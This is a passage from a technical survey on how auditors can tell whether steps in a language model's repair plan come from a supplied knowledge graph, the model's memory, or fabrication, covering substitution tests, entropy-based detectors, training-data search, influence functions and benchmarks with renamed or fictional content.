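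Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions about facts such as a film's director, and put one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In another version, the model first answered from memory and was then given the false sentence in the same conversation. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%, and all five models repeated the false answer less often when the fact was about something famous. When prompted to use their own knowledge, the models still repeated the false answer in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

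These figures are a reason not to extend the Qwen family's upward trend to the largest models. But they do not show that the largest models rarely use memory in ordinary work, because a single blunt sentence directly before the question is hard to overlook, and many of the facts were so obscure that a model may have had no firm memory of them.

An audit has to use the prompt that produced the original plan, and should run it in a new conversation. If the earlier plan, with its 40 newton metres, is still in the context, the test resembles the version in which the model had already committed itself. The earlier plan also contains another unedited copy of the number.

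### Spotting memory without a second plan

Substitution is slow because the model must generate a new answer for every value tested. Abbas and colleagues therefore compared ten methods on the same claims to see whether a score that takes less computation could predict the result of substitution. The table shows the AUROC of the main methods, averaged over the six models.

| Method | What it compares | Mean AUROC |
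|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | The claim with the passages | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out, largest effect | The claim's probability with and without one passage | 0.61 |
| Sentence contrast | The whole sentence's probability with and without all passages | 0.67 |
| Token contrast | The model's uncertainty at the disputed number, with and without all passages | 0.79 |

The entailment check did no better than guessing, and three other entailment models did little better. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they wrote. That doesn't fully account for the result here, because the edit had removed the remembered number from every passage, so a claim from memory contradicted the passage it cited. The explanation fits ordinary use, where memory and the passages usually agree. In this test, the entailment models did not detect the contradictions, and on the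 7B model they gave claims from memory a higher average score. A program that compared the numbers directly would have caught many of the mismatches, but it would not help with an unaltered graph, where the number is 40 in both sources.

Deletion scores did only slightly better than the entailment check. The researchers ran ContextCite on the 7B model and got an AUROC of 0.51. Their explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for a value without introducing a different one, so the score stays low whenever another passage or the model's memory can supply the same number.

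The token contrast looks only at the disputed number. It measures the model's uncertainty there as entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over all the tokens y that the model could write next. If eight numbers are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If one number has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, H is about 0.47 bits. The score is the change in H when the software removes the passages.

Suppose that the model gives eight torques equal probability without the graph, but gives 40 a probability close to 1 with it. The graph has removed nearly 3 bits of uncertainty, which suggests that the model needed it. For a famous date, uncertainty might fall only from 0.47 bits to almost zero, because the model already gave one date a high probability. A small change therefore suggests that the fact came from memory. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of how far the two sets of probabilities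 differ, did equally well.

Averaging over a whole sentence weakens the signal because most of its words would be easy to predict either way. But for the token contrast, the software was given the number in dispute, which a real detector would have to find. When the researchers scored every number in the 7B model's answers and took the most suspicious, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. A repair plan with many torques, clearances and part numbers would pose the same difficulty.

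### Knowing a fact and using it

Almost all the useful information in these scores came from the run without passages. With the passages present, the model's uncertainty at the disputed number did not help identify the source for five of the six models, and the sixth had only six cases from memory. Once the number is in the prompt, the model is confident whether or not it also remembers that number.

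The token contrast therefore mostly measures whether the model knew the answer beforehand. To see how far this differs from using that knowledge, Abbas and colleagues divided the 7B model's claims by whether it could produce the number without any passages:

| Could the model produce the number unaided? | Claims | From memory after the edit | Followed the altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 | 191 |
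| No | 205 | 6 | 199 |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it knew the original number, which is why the score works at all. But it still followed the altered passage in 191 of those 220 cases, so a detector that flagged every known fact would usually be wrong. Among the known facts alone, the token contrast had an AUROC of only 0.65.

Such a detector would attribute the draining step to memory even if the model copied it from the graph. The model already assigns the step a high probability without the graph, so adding the graph barely changes it. The researchers did not test probes of hidden states.

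Substitution has a subtler version of the same problem. It shows which source the model follows when the graph and its memory disagree, but the two agreed when the model wrote the original plan. A model could take 40 from the graph the first time, then fall back on memory when the graph contains 46. It could also write 40 from memory the first time, then follow the graph once the numbers conflict. The test does show whether changing the graph changes the plan, which a manufacturer needs to know when it is about to revise a torque.

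### When a flag is worth raising

Even a fairly good detector can do more harm than good when few claims come from memory. Let a false flag cost 1, for the time someone spends checking a sound citation, and let a missed claim from memory cost c. Precision, p, is the share of flags that are right. Each correct flag saves c and each false one costs 1, so F flags have a net benefit of:

F × [pc − (1 − p)] = F × [p(1 + c) − 1]

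This is positive only if:

p > 1 / (1 + c)

More than half the flags must be right if a miss and a false flag are equally harmful, but only more than a quarter must be right if a miss is three times as harmful.

If 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, a detector that catches half of them finds 40. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 920, it raises 92 false alarms, and its precision is 40 / 132, or about 30%. When missing a remembered claim is as bad as raising a false alarm (c = 1), using the detector is 92 − 40 = 52 units worse than flagging nothing. When a miss is three times as bad (c = 3), using the detector is 3 × 40 − 92 = 28 units better. The break-even point is c = 92 / 40 = 2.3.

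Abbas and colleagues found that precision never exceeded 45% on any of the six models, so flagging had no net benefit when false flags and misses counted equally, apart from a small gain on the long explanations that rested on four flags. When a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, the best flagging policy reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% on the 14B model but did not reduce it on three of the others.

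The right value of c depends on who uses the plan. It is low for a technician who only wants the correct torque, and high for a manufacturer about to revise the graph. False alarms also matter less if a flag triggers an automatic substitution test instead of a manual check. The detector needs only two passes through the model and no new text, so it could screen every number in a large set of plans, leaving the slower substitution test for the numbers it flags. For a single pump plan, testing every number directly is simpler.

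### Experiments on altered graphs

All the tests so far altered text. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that a model can follow an altered graph. Each problem gives a causal claim and lists which variables in a small system are correlated or independent. Qwen3.5-27B first draws a graph of causes and effects, then uses it to judge whether the claim must follow from the list.

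For 192 questions, the researchers gave the model a correct graph and then a different valid graph that reversed the claim's answer. Given only the graph and the claim, the model switched its answer to match the altered graph in 173 cases (90.1%). Reordering the entries of the correct graph changed just two answers, so the model was responding to the graph's content.

Only 28.1% of answers switched when the model could also see the original list of correlations, which contradicted the altered graph. The variables were letters such as A and B, so the model had no remembered facts about them to use. The conflict was between two parts of the prompt, as it was with the unedited titles. A pump manual pasted into the prompt beside the graph could likewise make the model seem to ignore the graph.

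Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested something closer to a conflict between a graph and a model's memory. They took 4,028 questions about real people, places and things, each with a matching part of Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. In one version, they replaced the answer in the graph with a false one. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose from four options that included the true answer, the false one and "insufficient information". It chose the true answer 60.9% of the time with the intact graph, but the false answer only 42.4% of the time with the altered one.

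Memory is a likely reason for the gap, since the remembered fact matches the answer in the intact graph and contradicts the one in the altered graph. But the published scores don't show how many of the answers that departed from the altered graph gave the true fact and how many gave another option. The model also missed nearly 40% of the questions with an intact graph, so some of its failures to follow the altered graph probably came from trouble reading it.

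In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) replaced the whole supplied graph with one for an unrelated question. Six commercial models answered 125 questions, and Canedo scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. When the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, the average score fell from 0.627 with the right graph to 0.231 with the wrong one. The remaining score came almost entirely from memory, since the average with the wrong graph was 0.551 on questions the models could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. When the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, the average with the wrong graph was 0.005.

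Supplying an unrelated graph mainly tests what the model does when facts are missing, rather than when they conflict, because the graph contains no competing answer. The test can check a whole plan at once. If the auditor supplies the graph for a different machine and the pump plan still includes draining and air bleeding, the model can produce those steps without the pump's graph. Canedo also reports that the models' output did not indicate that the graph was the wrong one.

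An older experiment suggested that a graph's content might hardly matter. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered every edge in the graphs used by question-answering and recommendation systems. They swapped relations between edges, rewired edges to other entities, or trained a program to pick false relations that would preserve the system's performance. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one system scored 68.0% with the original graph, 67.3% after the relations were swapped and 62.0% with no graph. A film recommender was similarly unaffected by false relations.

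The results varied. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, simple alterations removed the graph's benefit, and only the trained program's alterations preserved part of it. That program was trained to find harmless alterations, so its success shows that they exist but doesn't show that they are typical. The systems also differed from a prompted language model because they converted the graph into numbers with a separate component trained for the task. They may have benefited from the pattern of connections without using the stated facts.

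The experiment still shows a limit of auditing plans by their overall quality. If plans score just as well after someone corrupts the graph, the score evidently doesn't depend on the corrupted facts, but it can't show which steps came from memory. Raman and colleagues measured accuracy over whole test sets, whereas an auditor has to trace a particular value from the graph into the plan.

### Steps with nothing to replace

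Substitution works only on content that the graph and the plan share. The graph has no triple for bleeding air from the casing or for running a self-test, so the auditor has nothing to change for these steps, even though they are the ones that most need explaining. Both may well appear again when the auditor changes the torque to 46, but that wouldn't show where they came from.

The auditor could instead add a triple stating that the casing vents itself, and see whether the air-bleeding step disappears. If the step stays, the model probably either includes it by default or didn't infer from the new triple that it is unnecessary. If the step disappears, the graph can override it, but the auditor still can't tell whether the model remembered the step or made it up.

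Steps without numbers are hard to test even when the graph contains them. To test the draining step, the auditor could reverse a triple so that unbolting the cover comes before draining the casing. If the plan keeps the usual order, the model might have remembered it or inferred that opening a full pump spills water. The reversed order is as implausible as a date moved by 200 years. It would be better to reverse two steps whose order is arbitrary, such as cutting the power and closing the valves, though the result would apply only to that pair.

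A successful substitution may also identify the source of only part of a step. If the new plan includes "tighten the cover bolts to 46 newton metres", the number came from the graph, but the instruction to tighten the bolts could still have come from memory, because nearly every repair guide ends that way. Abbas and colleagues note the same limit in their own labels, which apply only to the disputed value, not the whole claim. To test the action as well, the auditor would have to replace it with another plausible one, such as fastening the cover with clips, and change every triple that mentions the bolts.

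## Telling remembered steps from fabricated ones

The graph has no triples for the pump's air-bleeding and self-test steps, so tests that delete or replace triples can't show whether the model remembered those steps or made them up.

Suppose the plan reads "Open the vent plug and bleed air from the casing before starting the pump" and, a line later, "Hold the control button for five seconds to run the self-test". Both instructions are specific and confidently worded, but a model can make up a button and a duration as fluently as it recalls a vent plug, so the detail doesn't show which step was remembered. Checking whether the pump has such a button wouldn't show this either, since a remembered step can also be false. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for made-up content, likewise compares a model's output with its training data and treats factual accuracy separately.

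### Asking the same question many times

Repeating a closed-book run shows how much the model's answers vary when it has no graph. The usual assumption is that a model gives much the same answer each time if it has learned a fact, and different answers if it is guessing.

Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, so researchers group the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Those are four answers in three groups. Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to these groups instead of to tokens, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets out:

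H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ = (answers in group k) / (all answers)

The table applies this to the pump, with invented answers and logarithms to base 2.

| Question, asked ten times without the graph | Answers grouped by meaning | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What comes between refitting the cover and starting the pump? | Bleed the air (8), check the motor's direction (1), oil the bearings (1) | 0.92 bits |
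| How does a technician start this pump's self-test? | Hold a button (3), use a menu (3), flip a switch (2), reconnect the power (1), it has no self-test (1) | 2.17 bits |

For the first question, the sum is 0.8 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.32. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 3.32 bits.

The wording of the questions affects the result. If a model has learned five sensible checks to make before starting a pump, it may name a different one each time, and the entropy will be high even though it made nothing up. The second question assumes there is a self-test, which encourages the model to invent one. This is partly intended, since invented details tend to vary, but it makes the two scores hard to compare.

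*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate question for each claim. The software generates 25 new responses to the original prompt, checks whether each one entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and computes the entropy over those three groups. For the pump, the auditor would request 25 plans without the graph. If 24 of them include air bleeding and one omits it, the entropy is 0.24 bits. The entropy is the same for a self-test that one plan includes and the other 24 never mention, so the auditor needs the counts as well as the score.

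Repetition requires only the model's text, so it works through an online service, unlike the comparison of token probabilities with and without the passages.

### Consistent, conflicting and absent knowledge

Entropy also doesn't show whether a model favours one answer or several. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that splits its answers 45%, 45% and 10% among three options with one that splits them 60%, 20% and 20%. Both have an entropy of about 1.37 bits, but the first model favours two answers equally and the second favours one.

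KScope sorts a model's knowledge of a question into five classes: consistent and correct, conflicting but including the correct answer, absent, conflicting and wrong, and consistent and wrong. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases of each question, collected 100 responses and ran a series of statistical tests:

1. If significantly more than half the responses are refusals or fall outside the options, the knowledge is absent.
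2. If the valid answers look like even guessing, it is also absent.
3. Otherwise, the software looks for two options that the model favours over the third.
4. If the model clearly prefers one of those two, its knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to nine open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on two medical and two general question sets. Without supplied text, the models' knowledge was more often consistent, whether right or wrong, than conflicting. When it was conflicting, the correct answer was usually among those the model favoured. Larger models in each family had more knowledge that was both consistent and correct, and all the models had less of it on the medical questions.

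Every question had three options, one of them correct. A plan has no list of options, and offering "run the self-test" as one could itself lead the model to choose it. Xiao and colleagues say the method extends to open questions but did not test it on them. The classes also describe only the model's answers, so "consistent and wrong" would cover both a self-test the model learned from a forum post and one it makes up every time.

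### Stable errors and unstable facts

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two question sets, but its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the researchers chose these errors for their lack of variation. The more worrying result is that larger models made fewer of the errors that varied, but not fewer self-consistent ones.

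Strong models can be very consistent even when they are wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4% of the questions in a law school admission test. The leading models made few errors, and those errors recurred in all five samples. These were reasoning questions, so a model can repeat a wrong answer without having remembered it.

A model can also know a fact and still get it wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answered correctly every time when asked directly, then induced wrong answers by asking for the same thing in another way. They sort errors by whether the model knows the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. Their class for a model that is certain but lacks the knowledge includes both memorised falsehoods and confident fabrications, which an auditor of the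 self-test step needs to tell apart.

Most of these studies cannot determine whether an answer was in the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that researchers have generally not established this for standard closed-book question sets. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and compared four-option questions by how often their subjects appeared in that data. Consistency in the table is the average share of samples that gave the model's most common answer.

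| Subject of the question | Correct, 7B model | Consistency, 7B | Correct, 32B model | Consistency, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears often in the training data | 86.5% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Appears once | 53.6% | 74.0% | 68.2% | 82.5% |
| News from after the model's release (two sets) | 33–34% | 73–74% | 44% | 79–80% |

The 7B model was no more consistent about subjects that appeared once in its training data than about events that could not have appeared there. Checking whether a model repeats an answer can therefore pick out well-documented facts, such as the need to bleed air from a pump, but a quirk that only one manual mentions may look just like a guess. The comparison is imperfect because Ye and colleagues counted exact names, which could have missed paraphrases, and dropped any news question that one of the models had answered correctly in an earlier check.

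Asking the model to judge its own answer did not solve the problem. The 32B model judged correctly 80% to 84% of the time on subjects from its training data but only 53% to 55% of the time on the news questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

Checking a step against a second model may be more useful. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If the first model's plan includes a self-test and a model from another developer never mentions one, the step is more likely to be peculiar to the first model. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

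### Searching the training text

When the training data is public, an auditor can look for the step there. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a response with everything its OLMo model learned from, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each. A stretch cannot continue past a full stop or a line break.
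2. Keep the stretches that are long and unusual, about one for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the request and the response.

In step 2, the software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. Four tokens that each make up one in 1,000 tokens of the training data give a product of 10⁻¹². Three rare tokens from a part number, each making up one in 100,000, give 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter stretch ranks higher. The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. An average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

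Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the output or as evidence for it. "Run the self-test" probably appears in thousands of appliance manuals, so the made-up step could match as easily as the air-bleeding step does. The auditor has to open the matching document to see which machine it describes.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured how often a training document contains the words of an answer only by coincidence. They searched the 97 million documents used to train nanochat, a family of small open models, for the answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. They retrieved a document containing the answer's words for 73.9% of the questions, but a language model confirmed that a document answered the question for only 66.2%. One question asked whom a Justin Bieber song was about. The expected answer was Rihanna, but a matching document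 mentioned her only in a sentence about Icelandic musicians.

Even a genuine match doesn't show that the model learned the fact. Without any supplied text, the nanochat models with about 2 billion parameters correctly answered only 20% to 25% of the questions whose answers were in their training data. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five. For questions with no confirmed document, one of these models was right only 0.8% of the time. On this evidence, a thorough search that finds nothing is a good reason to doubt that the model remembered a short factual answer.

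The same reasoning fails when searching for an exact sentence, because rewording removes the match. If the manuals contain "Vent the pump housing prior to start-up", an exact search for "bleed air from the casing before starting the pump" will not find it. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports that word-for-word overlap drops to zero as paraphrased passages get longer, which makes copied ideas look new. It proposes searching by meaning instead.

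*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for computer code. The system finds the 100 snippets closest in meaning, then ranks them by shared fragments of text, so it can recognise a copy even if some names have been changed. It outperformed a standard plagiarism detector by up to 5.4% on fragments of 60 tokens or more, but the step about bleeding air has fewer than 20 tokens.

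The researchers left out code that someone had edited more heavily or rewritten to do the same job. Such code might derive from one source or generalise over many, so they had no single right answer to test against. Plans have the same problem. OLMoTrace stops at line breaks, so it can match the lines of a pump plan to eight different documents, but it can't show whether any document contained the steps in that order.

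### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions address the causal question that a text search leaves open. They estimate how the model's output would change if its developer had trained it without a particular document, and they do so without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in simplified notation reads:

influence of document x on answer y = ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

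L is the model's prediction error, and the gradient ∇L shows how that error responds to a small change in each weight. The score is positive if the weight changes that make the model better at predicting the document also make it better at predicting the answer. H, the Hessian, corrects for how changes in different weights interact. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a large model researchers can only approximate it.

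Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) built on that work in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which studies two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring all the training data for one question would have taken about as much computation as the original training, so they sampled 5 million documents. They ranked these by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems per model.

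For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents instead tended to show how to solve that type of problem. Documents that gave the method for finding the slope of a line, in code or algebra, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others.

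A repair plan contains both kinds of content. A torque value is like the height of a mountain, which the model must have seen somewhere. Draining a machine before opening it is like the method for finding a slope, which a model can learn from many documents and apply to a case that none of them covers. This comparison is only suggestive, because Ruis and colleagues tested arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, not repair plans. They also scored only a small sample of the training data and ignored the later fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they consider this unlikely.

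Later work has made the scores look less dependable. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that, for neural networks, the scores measure how the model responds when a sentence gets more weight in training, and do not directly predict the effect of retraining without it. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published the first controlled test of influence functions on pretraining data. They trained small models on Wikipedia, then retrained them without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a known fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that name was very common.

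The first model had learned roughly 660 of 3,221 facts, and only 261 of those disappeared after the removal. The rest survived, perhaps because they could be inferred from related facts or because the filter missed some wordings. For the 261, where the removed sentences clearly mattered, the researchers checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. Only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Those partial matches are not necessarily mistakes, since a sentence about Paris may help a model learn about France. But an auditor looking for the document behind a step would mostly get documents on the same subject.

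Both models in each comparison were far smaller than current ones, and earlier studies suggest that influence functions behave differently at larger scales. Newer methods are faster. *STRIDE* (2026), which its developers checked against models trained on different subsets of the data, took 9.9 hours for a model of 1.38 billion parameters. Checking one pump plan this way would still take as much work as a research project, and it would require the training data.

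### A step assembled from many documents

No document in the training data describes the invented pump, so the model had to apply something it learned about other machines to write either step. This makes it harder to say that a model "retrieves" a step from its training.

| What the training data contains | Air bleeding | Self-test |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the step | Yes | Yes |
| A general practice that covers this pump | Yes | No |
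| The step for this particular pump | No | No |

The model remembered both steps according to the first row and neither according to the last. Only the middle row separates them, because bleeding the air is standard for pumps of this type, while only some machines have a self-test. Deciding whether a practice applies to a particular pump takes engineering judgement, which none of the search methods provides.

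It helps to divide a step into its claims before searching. "Hold the control button for five seconds to run the self-test" contains three claims: the pump has a control button, it has a self-test, and five seconds is the right time. The model may have remembered the five seconds from a dishwasher manual, but the step would still be a fabrication because the pump has no self-test.

Some new content is derived from supplied knowledge rather than remembered or fabricated. If the graph gives the torque only as 40 newton metres and the plan gives 29.5 pound-feet, the second number may not appear in any document about this pump. The model could have converted the graph's value using a method learned in training. An auditor who searched only for "29.5" would wrongly flag the step as fabricated.

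### When the training data is closed

The auditor can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to rely on the model's behaviour. Besides repeating the question and trying a second model, the auditor can ask about a pump that doesn't exist. HalluLens includes prompts of this kind. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) explains that they test whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

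Suppose the auditor makes up a model number for a pump and asks how to replace that pump's seal. If the language model describes a self-test for the made-up pump too, its description of one for the real pump is weak evidence that it learned about the real one. If it responds that the made-up pump is unfamiliar but consistently describes the same self-test for the real pump, it may have learned something about the real one, true or false. It will probably include bleeding the air in both answers, which would fit a general practice.

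Outside references can also help. Repair guides that recommend bleeding the air are evidence that the model remembered that step, and a manual for a related pump with a self-test would suggest where the idea of a self-test came from.

The developer could do much more. Liu and colleagues say their tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a company could search its own data for an auditor without publishing it. Some developers do publish their data. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, released the tokens used to train the base models in *Olmo 3* (2025), along with the larger pools of text from which it selected them. If an auditor with that access found the words of the self-test step in a dishwasher manual, and nothing comparable about pumps, that would be good evidence that the model had taken the feature from another machine.

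## Tests in which memory cannot help

An auditor who can't search a model's training data can still give the model a task with content that isn't in that data. If the model has never seen the parts and values in a graph, it can get them right only by reading the graph. Such a test shows how well the model works from supplied material alone, and a comparison with a familiar version of the same task shows how much the familiar content helps. The test doesn't show where the steps of an existing plan came from.

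### Renamed, fictional and recent content

Researchers make a task unfamiliar by renaming its content, inventing new content, or using facts newer than the model's training data. In each case they need a closed-book run to confirm that memory doesn't help.

Renaming changes the names in a real task, and sometimes the numbers, but keeps its structure. The model is tested closed-book on both versions. Its score on the original shows how much memory could contribute, and its score on the renamed version should be no better than guessing. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports one check in which a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored nearly zero after the researchers rewrote the standard's names and numbers. The model was still using its memory, but its remembered answers no longer matched the text.

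Fictional content has no familiar original, so it needs only one baseline, a closed-book run on the fictional task itself. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts invent material such as the legal system of an imaginary country, alter real documents, or collect obscure and very recent ones. Without this material, GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026). With it, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, the best result among ten models. By September 2026, the highest score in a newer comparison was still only 27.6%. The grading is strict, since a solution must meet every requirement on a checklist that averages about 17 items.

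CL-bench includes 471 tasks based on procedures such as operating instructions. In one of them, the model had to write a drone delivery workflow from invented documentation. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to call a function that the documentation didn't contain, but its workflow left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance. With a familiar system, a model might have filled in such a step from memory, which would have hidden that it had overlooked the instructions.

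Tests built on recent facts can use real names with their usual meanings, but a model released six months later may have trained on those facts. Researchers therefore have to repeat the closed-book run for every new model.

The closed-book score can be above zero. *Learning to Learn from Context* describes a check that keeps a question only if the model passes at least 60% of the checklist with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differ by at least 40 points. About a third of the generated questions failed at first. A question about the pump's torque would probably pass, but one about what to do before opening the casing would fail, because the model can answer it without the graph.

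### Planning with the names removed

Planning researchers often write tasks in PDDL, a formal language. A domain file defines the available actions, including what must be true before each one and what it changes. A task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a robot arm restacks blocks. Because the domain file defines every action, researchers can replace all the names without changing the problem or its solutions.

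*AlgoPilot* (2026) describes Mystery Blocksworld, an early disguised version of Blocksworld that used words such as "attack" and "succumb" for the actions. Those words have their own meanings, which may mislead a model, a problem that random strings avoid. Early language models failed almost completely with either kind of replacement name.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the test on stronger models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the models could not have memorised the solutions. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. A program called VAL then checked whether each plan was valid, regardless of how unusual or fluent it was. In the disguised version, the researchers replaced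 the name of every action, object and predicate (a property or relation, such as one block being on another) with a random string.

| Model | Solved with names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
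| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The best conventional planning program solved 234 tasks in both versions, since it does not use the meaning of names. The language models' losses therefore come from the change of names rather than from harder problems. Small differences may be due to chance, because each model tried each task only once. In one domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more tasks with random strings (41) than with meaningful names (31).

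Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its score on the disguised tasks but wrote much more reasoning for them, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. None of these models is current. A newer test, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), randomises only the names of objects and keeps action names such as "pick-up", so the task is still recognisable as stacking blocks.

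### When the model recognises the task

Replacing names with random strings doesn't hide a task's structure. The Gemini models expose their reasoning, which showed Corrêa and colleagues that Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out which domain it was given. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from the pattern of pushing boxes around a grid. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

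The model's total fell by seven tasks in both groups of domains, from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four. Recognition can't be the main explanation for the high score, because the model should then have lost far more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. However, a model might also benefit from a resemblance that it never mentions in its reasoning.

A model can more easily recognize a disguised person or place when the surrounding text stays the same. In *Youtu-GraphRAG*, Dong, An and colleagues (2025) created a set of questions called AnonyRAG from four classic novels, including *Moby-Dick* and *Middlemarch*. To stop models from answering from memory, they replaced the names of people and places with numbered tags, so that the harpooner Queequeg became PERSON#200 throughout. Without any retrieved text, DeepSeek-V3 answered 8% of the English questions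 correctly and 10% of the Chinese ones.

However, most of the questions don't suit that aim. In 1,103 of the 1,397, the model receives an anonymised question and answer and has to supply the original names. The anonymised novels should contain only tags, so the names have to come from the model's memory. One item mentions a story about a wedding feast where a guest mistakes the punchbowl for a finger-glass, and the model has to identify the storyteller as Queequeg. Retrieval raised accuracy on the English questions to 43%, perhaps partly because more text makes the novel easier to recognise. The other 294 questions are multiple choice and suit the aim better. One asks which physical traits a mother and daughter share, identifying both only by tags.

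### Scoring refusals and open answers separately

Dong and colleagues also tested ordinary questions with two prompts that differ only in their instructions for when the retrieved knowledge isn't enough. The model must then decline to answer in reject mode, but may answer from its own knowledge in open mode. The table gives the share of correct answers from DeepSeek-V3 with several retrieval systems, on two sets of questions that combine facts from different documents.

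| Retrieval system | HotpotQA, open | HotpotQA, reject | 2Wiki, open | 2Wiki, reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | not tested | 41.6% | not tested |
| G-Retriever | 49.0% | 6.7% | 35.8% | 5.0% |
| GraphRAG | 56.1% | 26.4% | 41.8% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary text search | 79.9% | 72.4% | 70.3% | 38.9% |
| Youtu-GraphRAG | 86.5% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 77.6% |

With G-Retriever, the model answers about half of the HotpotQA questions in open mode, slightly fewer than it answers with no retrieval. The reject score suggests that G-Retriever supplied very few of those answers. The gap between the open and reject scores is only a rough measure of memory. The earlier tests of strict instructions showed that a model told to abstain may also decline questions that its sources answer, and may still answer some questions from memory.

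The mode would also change how someone grades a plan. Suppose the model returns the six steps in the pump's graph and adds that the graph doesn't cover how to restart the pump. That answer is good in reject mode but incomplete in open mode.

### Replacing the content of a graph

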